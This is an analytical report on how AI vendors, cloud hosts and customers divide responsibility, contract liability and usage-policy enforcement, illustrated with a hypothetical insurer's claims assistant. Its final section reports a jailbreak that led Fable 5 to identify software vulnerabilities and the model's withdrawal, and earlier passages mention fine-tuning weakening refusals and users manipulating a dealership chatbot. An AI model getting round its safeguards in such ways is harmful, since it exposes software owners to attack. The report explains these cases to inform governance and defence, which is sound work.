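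The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) excuses customers from hardening a model against attacks, because they do not train it or have access to it. It also assigns continuous monitoring of the model's performance to the model provider and the company that built the application. An insurer that built its own assistant on a vendor's model should therefore read the application provider's checklist too, because the customer checklist alone might lead it to conclude that it need not monitor the assistant.

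The Cloud Security Alliance takes a different approach to incident response from CoSAI's. It asks every party to have a response plan and encourages customers to rehearse incidents with their vendors. This probably suits failures that cross company boundaries, but it does not specify who makes the final decision when the parties disagree.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

The frameworks disagree most clearly about fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application's developer responsible for it, and gives the cloud host a supporting role. Read literally, this would make Meta accountable for the insurer's tuned Llama model, even though Meta has never seen it.

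One possible solution is to treat the insurer as the model provider once it has tuned the model, but the insurer may not fit CoSAI's definition. The definition mentions companies that tune models, but then describes those that significantly modify a model "for distribution", and the insurer keeps its version private.

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* takes nearly the opposite position, stating that customers on PaaS services "own" fine-tuning, along with the choice of model and the prompts. A few paragraphs earlier, however, it states that Microsoft shares responsibility for tuning on those services. Shared responsibility fits Microsoft's practice better, since the company runs safety tests on some tuned models before customers can deploy them.

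The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes "foundational or fine-tuned" models. The insurer may or may not qualify, depending on whether offering an assistant to policyholders counts as distributing the model behind it.

If the tuned assistant helps a policyholder write a false claim, CoSAI's table assigns responsibility to Meta, while Microsoft's division assigns it mainly to the customer, the insurer. Microsoft's answer fits the facts better, because the insurer chose the training files. CoSAI also gives too small a role to the cloud host, which could repeat the general safety tests.

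### Does naming one owner help?

CoSAI mainly argues that assigning repairs in advance gets faults fixed faster. Without that, when an incident crosses several layers, each company blames another and the fault remains. This is plausible, but CoSAI offers no measurements of repair times. Its best-known examples are Air Canada's chatbot, whose false promise the airline had to honour, and a car dealership's chatbot, which customers manipulated into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. By CoSAI's account, nobody at either company had clearly taken charge of what the chatbot could promise. These examples are a good reason to name an owner inside a company, but they are little evidence about disputes between companies.

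Responsibility is harder to assign when a failure has several causes. Suppose Llama resists 95 of every 100 injection attempts and the insurer's filter catches four of the other five. Each company might reasonably think its own control was adequate, yet one attack in a hundred would still succeed. CoSAI's method assigns an owner to each control but not to the combination. Chuvala's advice to divide activities more finely works for uptime, because the customer can measure each service separately. It works less well when a model becomes misaligned through the interaction of its original training and the customer's data, because the fault may not appear in either one alone. The customer is the natural party to coordinate a repair, but it cannot make the developer retrain a model.

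The frameworks are not binding. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published its framework outside its formal standards process. The framework does not define consequences for a party that neglects its duties, leaving those to regulation, contracts and company policy.

Vendors also helped to write it. The named contributors include employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta, and the reviewers include employees of Google, Amazon and Anthropic. The listed affiliations include no bank, hospital or insurer. This is a reason for caution, but the result does not consistently favour vendors, since it makes developers accountable for their customers' fine-tuning.

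### Have contracts or auditors adopted the assignments?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can reply that a framework becomes binding once a contract includes it, and that auditors can check compliance even without a law. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues for audit reports similar to the standard ones that service companies already give their customers. Without such reports, it warns, an auditor faces a system that four parties have touched "with no clear accountability at any seam".

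In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance opened a scheme in which companies publish their answers to its AI questionnaire in a public register (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that customers do not rely solely on their vendors' audits, and to consider whether independent assessments cover the division of responsibility.

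There is limited evidence that companies use the AI questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) shows that a small Australian software company has published its answers to it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) and *Listings for xAI* (2026) include the older questionnaire for cloud services, which covers cloud security in general. All of these are self-assessments.

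CoSAI approved its framework only in May 2026, and there is no clear public evidence that a major vendor has written the framework's assignments of responsibility into a contract. In June 2026 a companion website still listed guides for xAI, Microsoft and Google services as future work. Chuvala wrote the guide to Anthropic's services independently, without endorsement from Anthropic or CoSAI.

Microsoft provides the clearest example of a vendor putting its own division of responsibilities into a contract. It says its Product Terms, which govern customers' use of its online services, set out how it and the customer divide operational and compliance duties. A customer that preferred CoSAI's version would have to negotiate for it. CoSAI's implementation plan allows one month for adding the assignments to vendor contracts, which seems too short for an insurer that spends $240,000 a year with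 a company the size of AWS.

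## Who pays under the standard contracts?

If the claims assistant gives bad advice and the insurer has to compensate its policyholders, the insurer's ability to recover any of that money from the vendor depends mainly on their contract. A warranty is a promise about the product, for instance that it will work as its manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against certain claims by outsiders and to pay what a court awards. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other.

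Large vendors publish standard terms, which apply unless the customer negotiates something else. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS, Microsoft and Google are broadly similar. The vendor promises little or nothing about the quality of the model's answers and leaves the customer responsible for how it uses them. The vendor defends the customer against claims over intellectual property, mainly copyright, but not against claims that an answer was wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also cap most other liability at a year's fees.

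### The terms side by side

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover all these points in one document. OpenAI splits them between its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, and a services agreement. The May 2025 version of that agreement contains a warranty, a cap and a customer's indemnity. A newer version took effect in January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, indicates that it keeps the 12-month cap.

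AWS puts its AI indemnity in its service terms and its general liability rules in a customer agreement, which AWS (2026) updated in June. Microsoft's Product Terms contain its AI rules, and a 2019 Microsoft subscription agreement shows its usual warranty and liability cap. Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, has a similar cap from the Microsoft Customer Agreement. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* is an automated summary of Google's October 2026 terms, so a customer should check the exact wording.

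| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on quality | Service matches its documentation (2025 agreement) | None for test versions; otherwise see the Customer Agreement | Service meets its service-level agreement (2019 agreement) | None, as far as the law allows |
| Checking outputs | Customer, who must also warn users | Customer | Customer must ensure that its use is lawful | Customer answers for its application | Customer answers for its application |
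| Vendor defends customer against | Intellectual-property claims over use, training data and outputs | Intellectual-property claims over the service and outputs | Intellectual-property claims over outputs of listed Amazon services | Intellectual-property claims over products and outputs | Intellectual-property claims over training data and outputs of listed services |
| Main exclusions | Customer's data; changed outputs; combinations with other products | Unused safety features; no right to inputs or tuning files; changed outputs; combinations | Infringing inputs; unused filters; claims caused by fine-tuning | Disabled filters; missing safeguards; no right to inputs or tuning data | No right to tuning data; use after notice of a claim; free use |
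| Customer defends vendor against | Claims related to inputs or prohibited use | Claims related to the customer's application, its content or a breach | See the Customer Agreement | Intellectual-property claims over its data or application; prohibited use; high-risk use | Claims over its data or application; prohibited use |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees; indemnities uncapped | 12 months' fees; indemnities and gross negligence uncapped | Output indemnity uncapped; 12 months' payments for test versions | 12 months' payments; duty to defend uncapped | Check the signed agreement |
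| Agents' actions | Customer, as activity under its account | Customer | Customer, for payments its agents make | Customer, for agents it builds | Customer's indemnity includes prohibited use of agents |

### What vendors promise about the answers

Anthropic warrants only that it is authorised to make the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It supplies the answers "as is" and warns that they may be false or incomplete. The insurer must decide whether the answers suit its purpose and when a person should review them, and must tell policyholders not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This warning is awkward for a claims assistant because policyholders use it to avoid working through the policy themselves.

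OpenAI went slightly further in its 2025 agreement by warranting that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that the model could read a 200-page file and the service dropped half the pages, the insurer would have a reasonable complaint. But OpenAI declined to guarantee accurate answers and made the customer solely responsible for evaluating them, so wrong advice about flood cover would probably not breach the warranty.

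Microsoft's 2019 warranty for online services covers only the service-level agreement, which typically sets a target for how much of the time the service is available. Microsoft could therefore meet the warranty even if a claims assistant gave wrong answers every day.

Paying Microsoft's own consultants to build the assistant would change little. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that Microsoft promises the consultants will work with professional care, and that it will repeat the work or refund the price if a customer complains within 90 days. Since August 2026, however, Microsoft has given no warranty on the code, prompts or agents the consultants deliver, even when the customer has paid for them. A separately negotiated services agreement can change that.

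### Copyright cover and its conditions

Copyright is the area where the vendors accept substantial risk. A customer can't tell whether a paragraph from a model closely follows somebody's book, and had no say in which books the developer used for training. Google Cloud describes its protection as two indemnities, one for claims about the training data and one for claims about the output. Anthropic covers both kinds of claim in a single clause.

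The vendors' indemnities differ more in their exclusions than in what they promise. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer or its users disable, ignore or do not use a relevant safety feature, filter or citation tool. AWS excludes customers who interfere with its filters or fail to turn them on. Microsoft requires customers to leave its safety systems working and, where they can configure those systems, to add the safeguards listed in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. According to SAMexpert, these safeguards are required even if the customer never changes the default settings. Anthropic has no equivalent condition.

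These conditions give customers a financial reason to keep safety features on, but the protection at stake covers only intellectual property. If the insurer wants to relax Microsoft's violence filter so that policyholders can describe an assault, it should first check whether the change affects its copyright protection, even though the filter was never meant to catch copied text.

Fine-tuning adds another condition. OpenAI excludes claims where the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files that produced the output. Microsoft has a similar rule, and Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* include one from Google. Many of the insurer's 5,000 claim files will contain surveyors' reports and photographs that belong to other people, though the insurer may assume that it owns the files. AWS goes further and excludes any claim that would not have arisen without the fine-tuning, even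 if the insurer had every right to use the files.

Small differences in wording can change who pays. Anthropic's exclusions apply "to the extent" that a claim arises from, for example, combining its service with other technology, so Anthropic might still pay for the rest of the claim. OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the customer modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't supply. Read literally, that could remove the cover from almost any customer that builds its own product, including an insurer whose software inserts the model's answers into a claims page. OpenAI may not intend so broad a reading, but the insurer should ask it to confirm that in writing.

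Trials and test versions usually have less protection. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities, and Microsoft excludes early access previews from its copyright commitment. Anthropic and Google cover only paid use, and AWS covers only features that are generally available. An insurer that tries a preview model on real policyholders may therefore have no copyright cover during the trial.

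### What the customer must pay the vendor

Customers also indemnify vendors, and the indemnities they give can be broader than the ones they receive. Anthropic's customers must defend it against outsiders' claims related to prohibited uses or to the data that they and their users submit. A policyholder's question is data that a user submits, so Anthropic could argue that this clause covers a claim about the answer. The insurer could reply that the fault was in the answer, not the question.

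OpenAI had a clearer right under its 2025 agreement, which made the customer indemnify it against claims related to the customer's own application. If policyholders sued OpenAI over the claims assistant, the insurer would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and the cap would not apply. OpenAI's indemnity to the insurer was also uncapped, but it covered only intellectual property claims.

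Among the vendors, Microsoft puts the most responsibility on the customer for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must design its product so that people and property remain reasonably safe if the service fails. The customer must also pay any claims against Microsoft that arise from the high-risk use, without a cap, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. The clause is plainly relevant to hospitals and power stations, but it could also affect an insurer whose assistant tells people what to do in a flooded house.

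Google's customers defend it against claims arising from their data, their applications and their breaches of its acceptable use policy. In October 2026 Google extended this indemnity to breaches involving AI agents.

### Who pays for what an agent does?

OpenAI added the plainest rule for its agent features, which include a product called "dots". The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agents, and is responsible for their actions, including any purchases, and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. The 2025 agreement had much the same effect for an agent that the insurer builds itself on OpenAI's API, because it made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

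Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they create with its AI services, even if they started from a Microsoft template. AWS's AgentCore Payments, a preview service, lets agents make payments. Customers who use it must test it, monitor it and add suitable safeguards, such as human approval. They are also solely responsible for the transactions and any disputes.

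Under the standard terms of OpenAI and Microsoft, the customer remains responsible even for highly autonomous agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, by contrast, would have the platform's supplier share accountability for them. If the insurer lets its assistant pay small claims without approval and the assistant pays 400 of them twice, the insurer should expect to bear the loss unless it can show that the vendor broke a specific promise.

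AWS covers some agents against intellectual-property claims. In August it added three services to its indemnified list, including a DevOps Agent and a Security Agent (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). This coverage would help if an agent copied somebody's code, but not if the agent deleted a customer's database.

### Whose contract applies on a cloud platform?

A customer that uses one company's model through another company's cloud usually accepts two sets of terms. AWS treats other developers' models on Bedrock as third-party content, and customers also agree to the terms of each model they use. Where the developer is the seller, as Anthropic is for Claude, AWS only sends the invoice, but its marketplace rules also apply.

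Which company the insurer can claim against therefore depends on what failed and who sold the model. If AWS's machines cut off the end of a long document, the claim is against AWS, because Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. If Claude misread a complete document, any claim over the model's behaviour is against Anthropic. The insurer would need AWS's technical records to tell which of these happened.

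Claude Platform on AWS is simpler, because Anthropic's commercial terms apply and most claims therefore belong with Anthropic.

A cloud host's copyright indemnity often covers only its own models. AWS's list of covered products consists of Amazon's models and services, with none from Meta, Anthropic or Alibaba. The foundation models on Google Cloud's list, such as Gemini and Imagen, are all Google's own. A customer using another developer's model therefore needs to look for an indemnity in that developer's terms. There may not be one if the model is open-weight and free to download.

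Microsoft's liability for a model depends partly on who sells it. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), since June it has classed a model as a "Non-Microsoft Product" unless Microsoft provides the model itself or Azure, its cloud business, sells it. Under a reseller's copy of the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Microsoft accepts no liability for such products, and the customer's contract is with their publisher. Customers must still follow Microsoft's code of conduct when they use these models.

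Microsoft's copyright commitment normally covers the output of assistants built with its Copilot Studio tool. But SAMexpert notes that a customer who connects an outside model loses cover for that model's output, unless the model runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with the required safeguards.

### How much could the insurer recover?

Suppose the assistant tells 600 policyholders with water damage to leave everything untouched until an inspector arrives. Mould spreads while they wait and adds an average of $5,000 to each repair. The insurer accepts that the advice was wrong and pays the extra $3 million. It had bought the model directly from Anthropic and paid the full $240,000 over the previous year.

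The insurer would struggle to identify a promise that Anthropic broke, because Anthropic never warranted that the answers would be right and made the insurer responsible for checking them. The insurer could argue that Anthropic was negligent in training or testing the model, but the limits on liability cover negligence too.

Even if the insurer won that argument, Anthropic could reply that money paid to policyholders is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. An arbitrator would decide this under California law or, for European customers, usually Irish law. If the insurer won on that point too, the cap would limit its recovery to $240,000, or 8 per cent of the loss. The insurer or its own insurers would bear the other $2.76 million. Because the cap depends on fees already paid, a newer customer that had paid at the same rate for three months could recover at most $60,000.

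The indemnity would not help, since nobody has alleged an intellectual property violation. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement the result would be similar, except that neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The insurer might recover much more if it could prove that OpenAI knew of the fault and recklessly ignored it. If the model came from Microsoft, the insurer might even owe money. Mould is physical damage, so if policyholders sued Microsoft, Microsoft could argue that this was high-risk use and ask the insurer to pay.

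Suppose instead the advice was correct but the assistant had copied it from a home-repair guide, whose publisher sues the insurer and wins $3 million. Anthropic would have to defend the case and pay the whole award, which is more than 12 times the insurer's annual fees. The insurer would have to notify Anthropic promptly, cooperate, and let it choose the lawyers and run the defence.

The result could change again if the insurer had added the guide to the assistant's document library, because Anthropic doesn't cover copying that comes from the customer's own data. If the insurer's documents accounted for a third of the award and the model's training for the rest, Anthropic might owe $2 million.

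| Source of the model | Most the vendor might owe for wrong advice | Most the vendor might owe for copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, directly | $240,000, and quite possibly nothing | $3 million, less any share caused by the insurer's data |
| OpenAI, directly (2025 agreement for the cap) | $240,000, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | $3 million, or nothing if an exclusion applies |
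| AWS, with a tuned Amazon Nova model | Depends on the AWS Customer Agreement | $3 million, or nothing if fine-tuning caused the copying |
| AWS, with a tuned Llama model | Depends on the AWS Customer Agreement | Nothing under AWS's output indemnity |

The last row describes the Llama-based assistant that the insurer might run on Bedrock. That insurer has the least protection of the four because it relies on another developer's model and has also changed it.

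These figures cover only what the insurer can recover from its vendor. The cap does not bind the policyholders, who never agreed to it, but their own claims involve separate legal questions.

### What surveys of contracts show

TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, found that 17 per cent of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent of other software contracts. The gap suggests that AI vendors are more cautious than other software companies, although these percentages count an obscure start-up's terms the same as OpenAI's, which cover far more customers. Such a warranty may also have little practical value. OpenAI gave one, and it would probably not have helped the insurer with any of its 600 policyholders.

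The academic studies are less useful for business customers. Pandit and colleagues (March 2026) examined six consumer services, a small sample from a different market. Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate contracts for consumers, and consumer law in many countries restricts what liability a company can exclude.

An earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, covered a wider range of developers and companies building on their models. They collected terms in early 2023 and concentrated on copyright and data protection. They concluded that vendors were presenting themselves as neutral platforms, much as social media companies do, even though their models generate the content. That criticism still seems fair when a model gives wrong advice, since customers remain responsible for checking answers, but it is out of date for copyright because Microsoft, Google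 and OpenAI announced their output indemnities later in 2023.

### The vendors' case for these terms

Vendors can make a good case for limiting their liability. They sell the same model to a school, a bank and a software company, and cannot predict what each will do with it. Microsoft notes in its high-risk clause that customers may use modern technology in new ways and must consider whether their use is safe. The insurer knows how many policyholders it has and what a wrong answer could cost them, while the vendor may know neither.

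Price is the other main argument for the limits. A $3 million payment would equal twelve and a half years of the insurer's fees. If such a loss had a 1 per cent chance each year, covering it would cost the vendor an average of $30,000 a year, which it could add to the price. At 10 per cent, the average would be $300,000 a year, more than the insurer pays for the model. A vendor that couldn't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones would need to charge everyone more or turn some away. Anthropic's customers accept in the contract that the limits are an essential part of the bargain.

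A fault in a popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once. Ordinary insurance works because most policyholders don't make claims at the same time, but a bad model update can affect every customer on the same day. Without liability caps, a single mistake might bankrupt a smaller developer.

But vendors accept a similar risk for copyright. A dispute over training data could also affect every customer, and its cost is hard to predict. One reason for the difference is that the developer chose the training data and is much better placed than its customers to defend that choice in court. Another is that many companies would hesitate to publish a model's output if they might be sued for it.

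The first of these reasons also applies to faults in base training, since the developer is usually best placed to know about a fault that affects many customers. The case for a low cap is therefore strong when the harm comes from the insurer's claim files, its system prompt or an unusual use, but much weaker when the original model gives the same dangerous answer to anyone who asks. The standard terms treat the two cases alike, so a developer has little contractual reason to spend more on preventing the second kind of harm, although it may have legal and commercial reasons to do so.

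### What large buyers negotiate

Customers who spend enough can often negotiate the standard terms. Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. Large software buyers commonly ask for narrower exclusions and a higher cap, often a separate one for data breaches. With a cap of three years' fees, the insurer, which spends $240,000 a year, could recover at most $720,000, less than a quarter of the loss. Covering the whole loss would take a cap of twelve and a half years' fees, which a customer spending that amount is unlikely to get.

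Buyers can also try to keep the terms from changing. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Microsoft keeps its terms the same during a subscription and applies the new ones at renewal. An older agreement for US government buyers bound customers to the OpenAI policies in force when it took effect, so later versions would not automatically apply. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised all business customers that it would not materially weaken its output indemnity without their written consent.

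A higher cap has little value if the vendor has made no promise it could break. The insurer might gain more if the vendor made a few specific commitments, such as to repeat its general safety tests after fine-tuning, share the results and report serious faults within a set number of days. These commitments cover the vendor's own work, so it can price them without knowing anything about mould. If the vendor skipped the tests, the insurer could point to a broken promise and ask for the cost of compensating policyholders to count as a direct loss.

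## Who sets the rules of use, and who can cut a customer off?

An acceptable use policy is the part of a contract that lists what a customer may not do with a model. A customer who breaks the policy can lose access to the service, and several companies may have the power to cut off that access.

### How the rules add up

If the insurer runs its claims assistant on an untuned Claude model through Bedrock, several sets of rules apply to each policyholder's question. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and the people who use those customers' products. AWS (2025) applies both its general acceptable use policy and its Responsible AI Policy, which covers other companies' models as well as its own. The insurer also has its own terms with policyholders. A request must satisfy all of these, so the strictest rule on any subject is the one that matters.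 The insurer would still be subject to a cloud provider's AI rules if it moved to Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft also applies its AI code of conduct to other companies' models.

The rules can also change during a contract. OpenAI announced its latest policies on 21 October 2026 and put them into effect 30 days later. Microsoft may update its code of conduct and requires customers to follow the newest version.

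### Weapons, surveillance and serious decisions

The policies overlap heavily on subjects such as child abuse and fraud. They differ more on weapons, surveillance and decisions that seriously affect people, as a comparison with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, making or testing weapons, and no targeting software | No developing, buying or using weapons | No lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | No separate weapons rule in its AI code, but a general ban on inflicting harm |
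| Surveillance | No tracking people without their consent | No monitoring of private information without authorisation; police and intelligence uses need approval | No unlawful tracking or monitoring | No unlawful tracking, and no persistent tracking without valid consent |
| Serious decisions | A qualified person must review them, with exceptions for some favourable ones | No automated high-stakes actions without human review | Customer must assess the risks and add appropriate oversight | Appropriate human oversight |

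AWS's weapons rule would allow a system that fires only after a person approves, while Anthropic bans work on targeting software even with a person in charge. A defence contractor using Claude on Bedrock would therefore have to follow Anthropic's stricter rule. Anthropic may agree different limits with government customers, and its dispute with the Pentagon is about those limits. OpenAI may approve exceptions for particular partners, but it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance.

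AWS's surveillance rule follows the law, so it is weakest where the law permits the most. Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules generally depend on whether the person consented. Anthropic allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account. An insurer that wants Claude to look for suspicious patterns in a policyholder's claims should probably get the policyholder's agreement first.

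Anthropic's rules on high-risk uses affect the claims assistant most. These uses include deciding the outcome of an insurance claim and determining coverage. A qualified person with authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The insurer must also tell the policyholder that AI helped to produce it. An assistant that tells people whether their loss looks covered, with no employee checking, may well break the review rule. Explaining in general terms how the policy treats burst pipes would be safer, because Anthropic does not require review of general information.

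Anthropic exempts the payment of a claim from human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the policyholder and the law permits it. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in insurance and gives no similar exemption. An assistant that automatically paid small claims in full could therefore comply with Anthropic's policy and break OpenAI's. Microsoft and AWS ask for "appropriate" oversight, which gives the insurer more freedom but less certainty that the vendor will agree with its judgement.

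### Who passes the rules on to users?

A policyholder has no contract with Anthropic and will probably never read its policy. The insurer therefore has to build Anthropic's rules into its own terms and software. OpenAI requires its API customers to make sure their users follow its documentation, and AWS forbids customers to "facilitate or allow" prohibited uses by others.

Microsoft gives customers the most detailed instructions. They must control what goes into and comes out of their applications, look for fraudulent behaviour by users, test continuously, and give users a way to report problems. They must also disclose that AI produced an answer. Anthropic requires a similar disclosure for public chatbots, at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

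Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models. An insurer does not need approval just because it builds a model into its claims service.

Passing on the rules does not fully protect the insurer. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if any of the customer's users breaks the usage policy. If a policyholder uses the assistant to write a false claim, Anthropic could suspend the insurer even if the insurer had forbidden such use. Suspension over one claim is unlikely, but an organised group submitting hundreds of false claims could cause the insurer to lose the whole service. The insurer's best protection is to find and block such users before Anthropic does.

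### From a blocked answer to a closed account

Enforcement usually becomes more severe in stages, though a vendor can skip some of them in an emergency.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated block | Not in itself a sign of a violation | Customer may not get around safeguards | Customer may not get around filters | May also limit topics that its code allows |
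| Request for information | Customer must cooperate with reasonable requests | No such duty in its usage policies | Customer must explain its intended uses and compliance | No such duty in its AI code |
| Suspension | On reasonable belief, with reasonable efforts to give written notice | When it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect anyone | Under its Acceptable Use Policy | Reasonable notice, unless it believes immediate action is required |
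| Termination | 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law prohibits the service | Aims to revoke access immediately for a serious violation | Under its Acceptable Use Policy | Loss of access at its sole discretion |
| Challenge | 45 days to resolve the dispute, then arbitration | Appeal to OpenAI | None in its Responsible AI Policy | None in its AI code |

The mildest step is an automated block on one request. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Customers with a legitimate need, such as security researchers, can apply for adjusted safeguards in certain fields. If the blocks continue or other evidence suggests misuse, Anthropic may send a warning or slow the customer's access.

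A request for information gives the customer a chance to explain. Anthropic can ask the customer to verify its identity and how it uses the service, and AWS can ask about the customer's intended uses. An insurer can answer quickly if it has kept records of its human reviews and the users it has blocked. If it answers slowly, it could be suspended over a misunderstanding.

Anthropic can suspend all or part of a service if it reasonably believes that the customer or a user has broken the rules. It can also suspend for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as an attack on its systems, a large increase in its costs or the loss of a supplier it depends on. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but there is no minimum notice period, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. AWS publishes the same clause in the Anthropic terms for Bedrock, so it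 also applies to customers whose model runs on AWS's machines.

Suppose Anthropic wrongly suspends an insurer whose assistant handles 200 claims a day. The contract gives the parties 45 days to settle the dispute before either can go to arbitration, during which the assistant would miss 9,000 claims. The insurer could ask a court for an urgent order to restore the service, but it would have to overcome a contract that allows suspension on reasonable belief. It also could not expect compensation for the missed claims, even though the suspension was a mistake.

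Microsoft promises in its Product Terms to suspend a service for acceptable-use violations only as far as reasonably necessary. But its AI code of conduct lets Microsoft alone decide whether a customer that has broken the rules loses access. A customer would want written confirmation that the limits in the Product Terms also apply to violations of the code.

A vendor's last step is to end the contract. Anthropic can do this for any reason with 30 days' notice, and a customer accused of a serious breach has 30 days to correct it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do. OpenAI had to notify them of such an update, and they then had five business days to decide.

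OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI reviews appeals against its decisions. But it is hard to judge how often vendors cut customers off by mistake, because there are no clear public figures for how many business customers the four vendors have suspended or later restored. A total for all accounts would not be enough, because it would count a spammer's free account the same as a hospital's.

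### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's best-known use of these powers followed a Guardian article of 6 August 2025, which reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibited such use.

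Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence for parts of the article, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some for storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

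Microsoft could cut off the unit but lacked much of the information it needed to decide whether it should. Billing records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data, but not that the data is intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A ban on surveillance is much harder to enforce when no such source comes forward.

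The decision came 50 days after the article. The Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer them to AWS. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces that account and notes that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. If the account is right, Microsoft closed the storage after the unit had moved the recordings. A vendor can disrupt a customer's work by cutting it off, but it cannot prevent a well-resourced customer from moving to another vendor.

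### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Customers lost access to both models three days after the release.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that led Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also raised concerns. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw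 the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, without explaining the threat.

Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had required a licence for any export of the models and treated remote access by a foreign person as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

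Anthropic suspended access for everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On Bedrock it needed AWS's help. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the order arrived, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Pingoru (2026), an outage tracker, preserved the notice. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

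Access returned in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return the next day. Anthropic promised to restore access on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working on Bedrock on 1 July, after customers had gone almost three weeks without it.

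In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and to report significant jailbreaks to it.

### Was the order justified?

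Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

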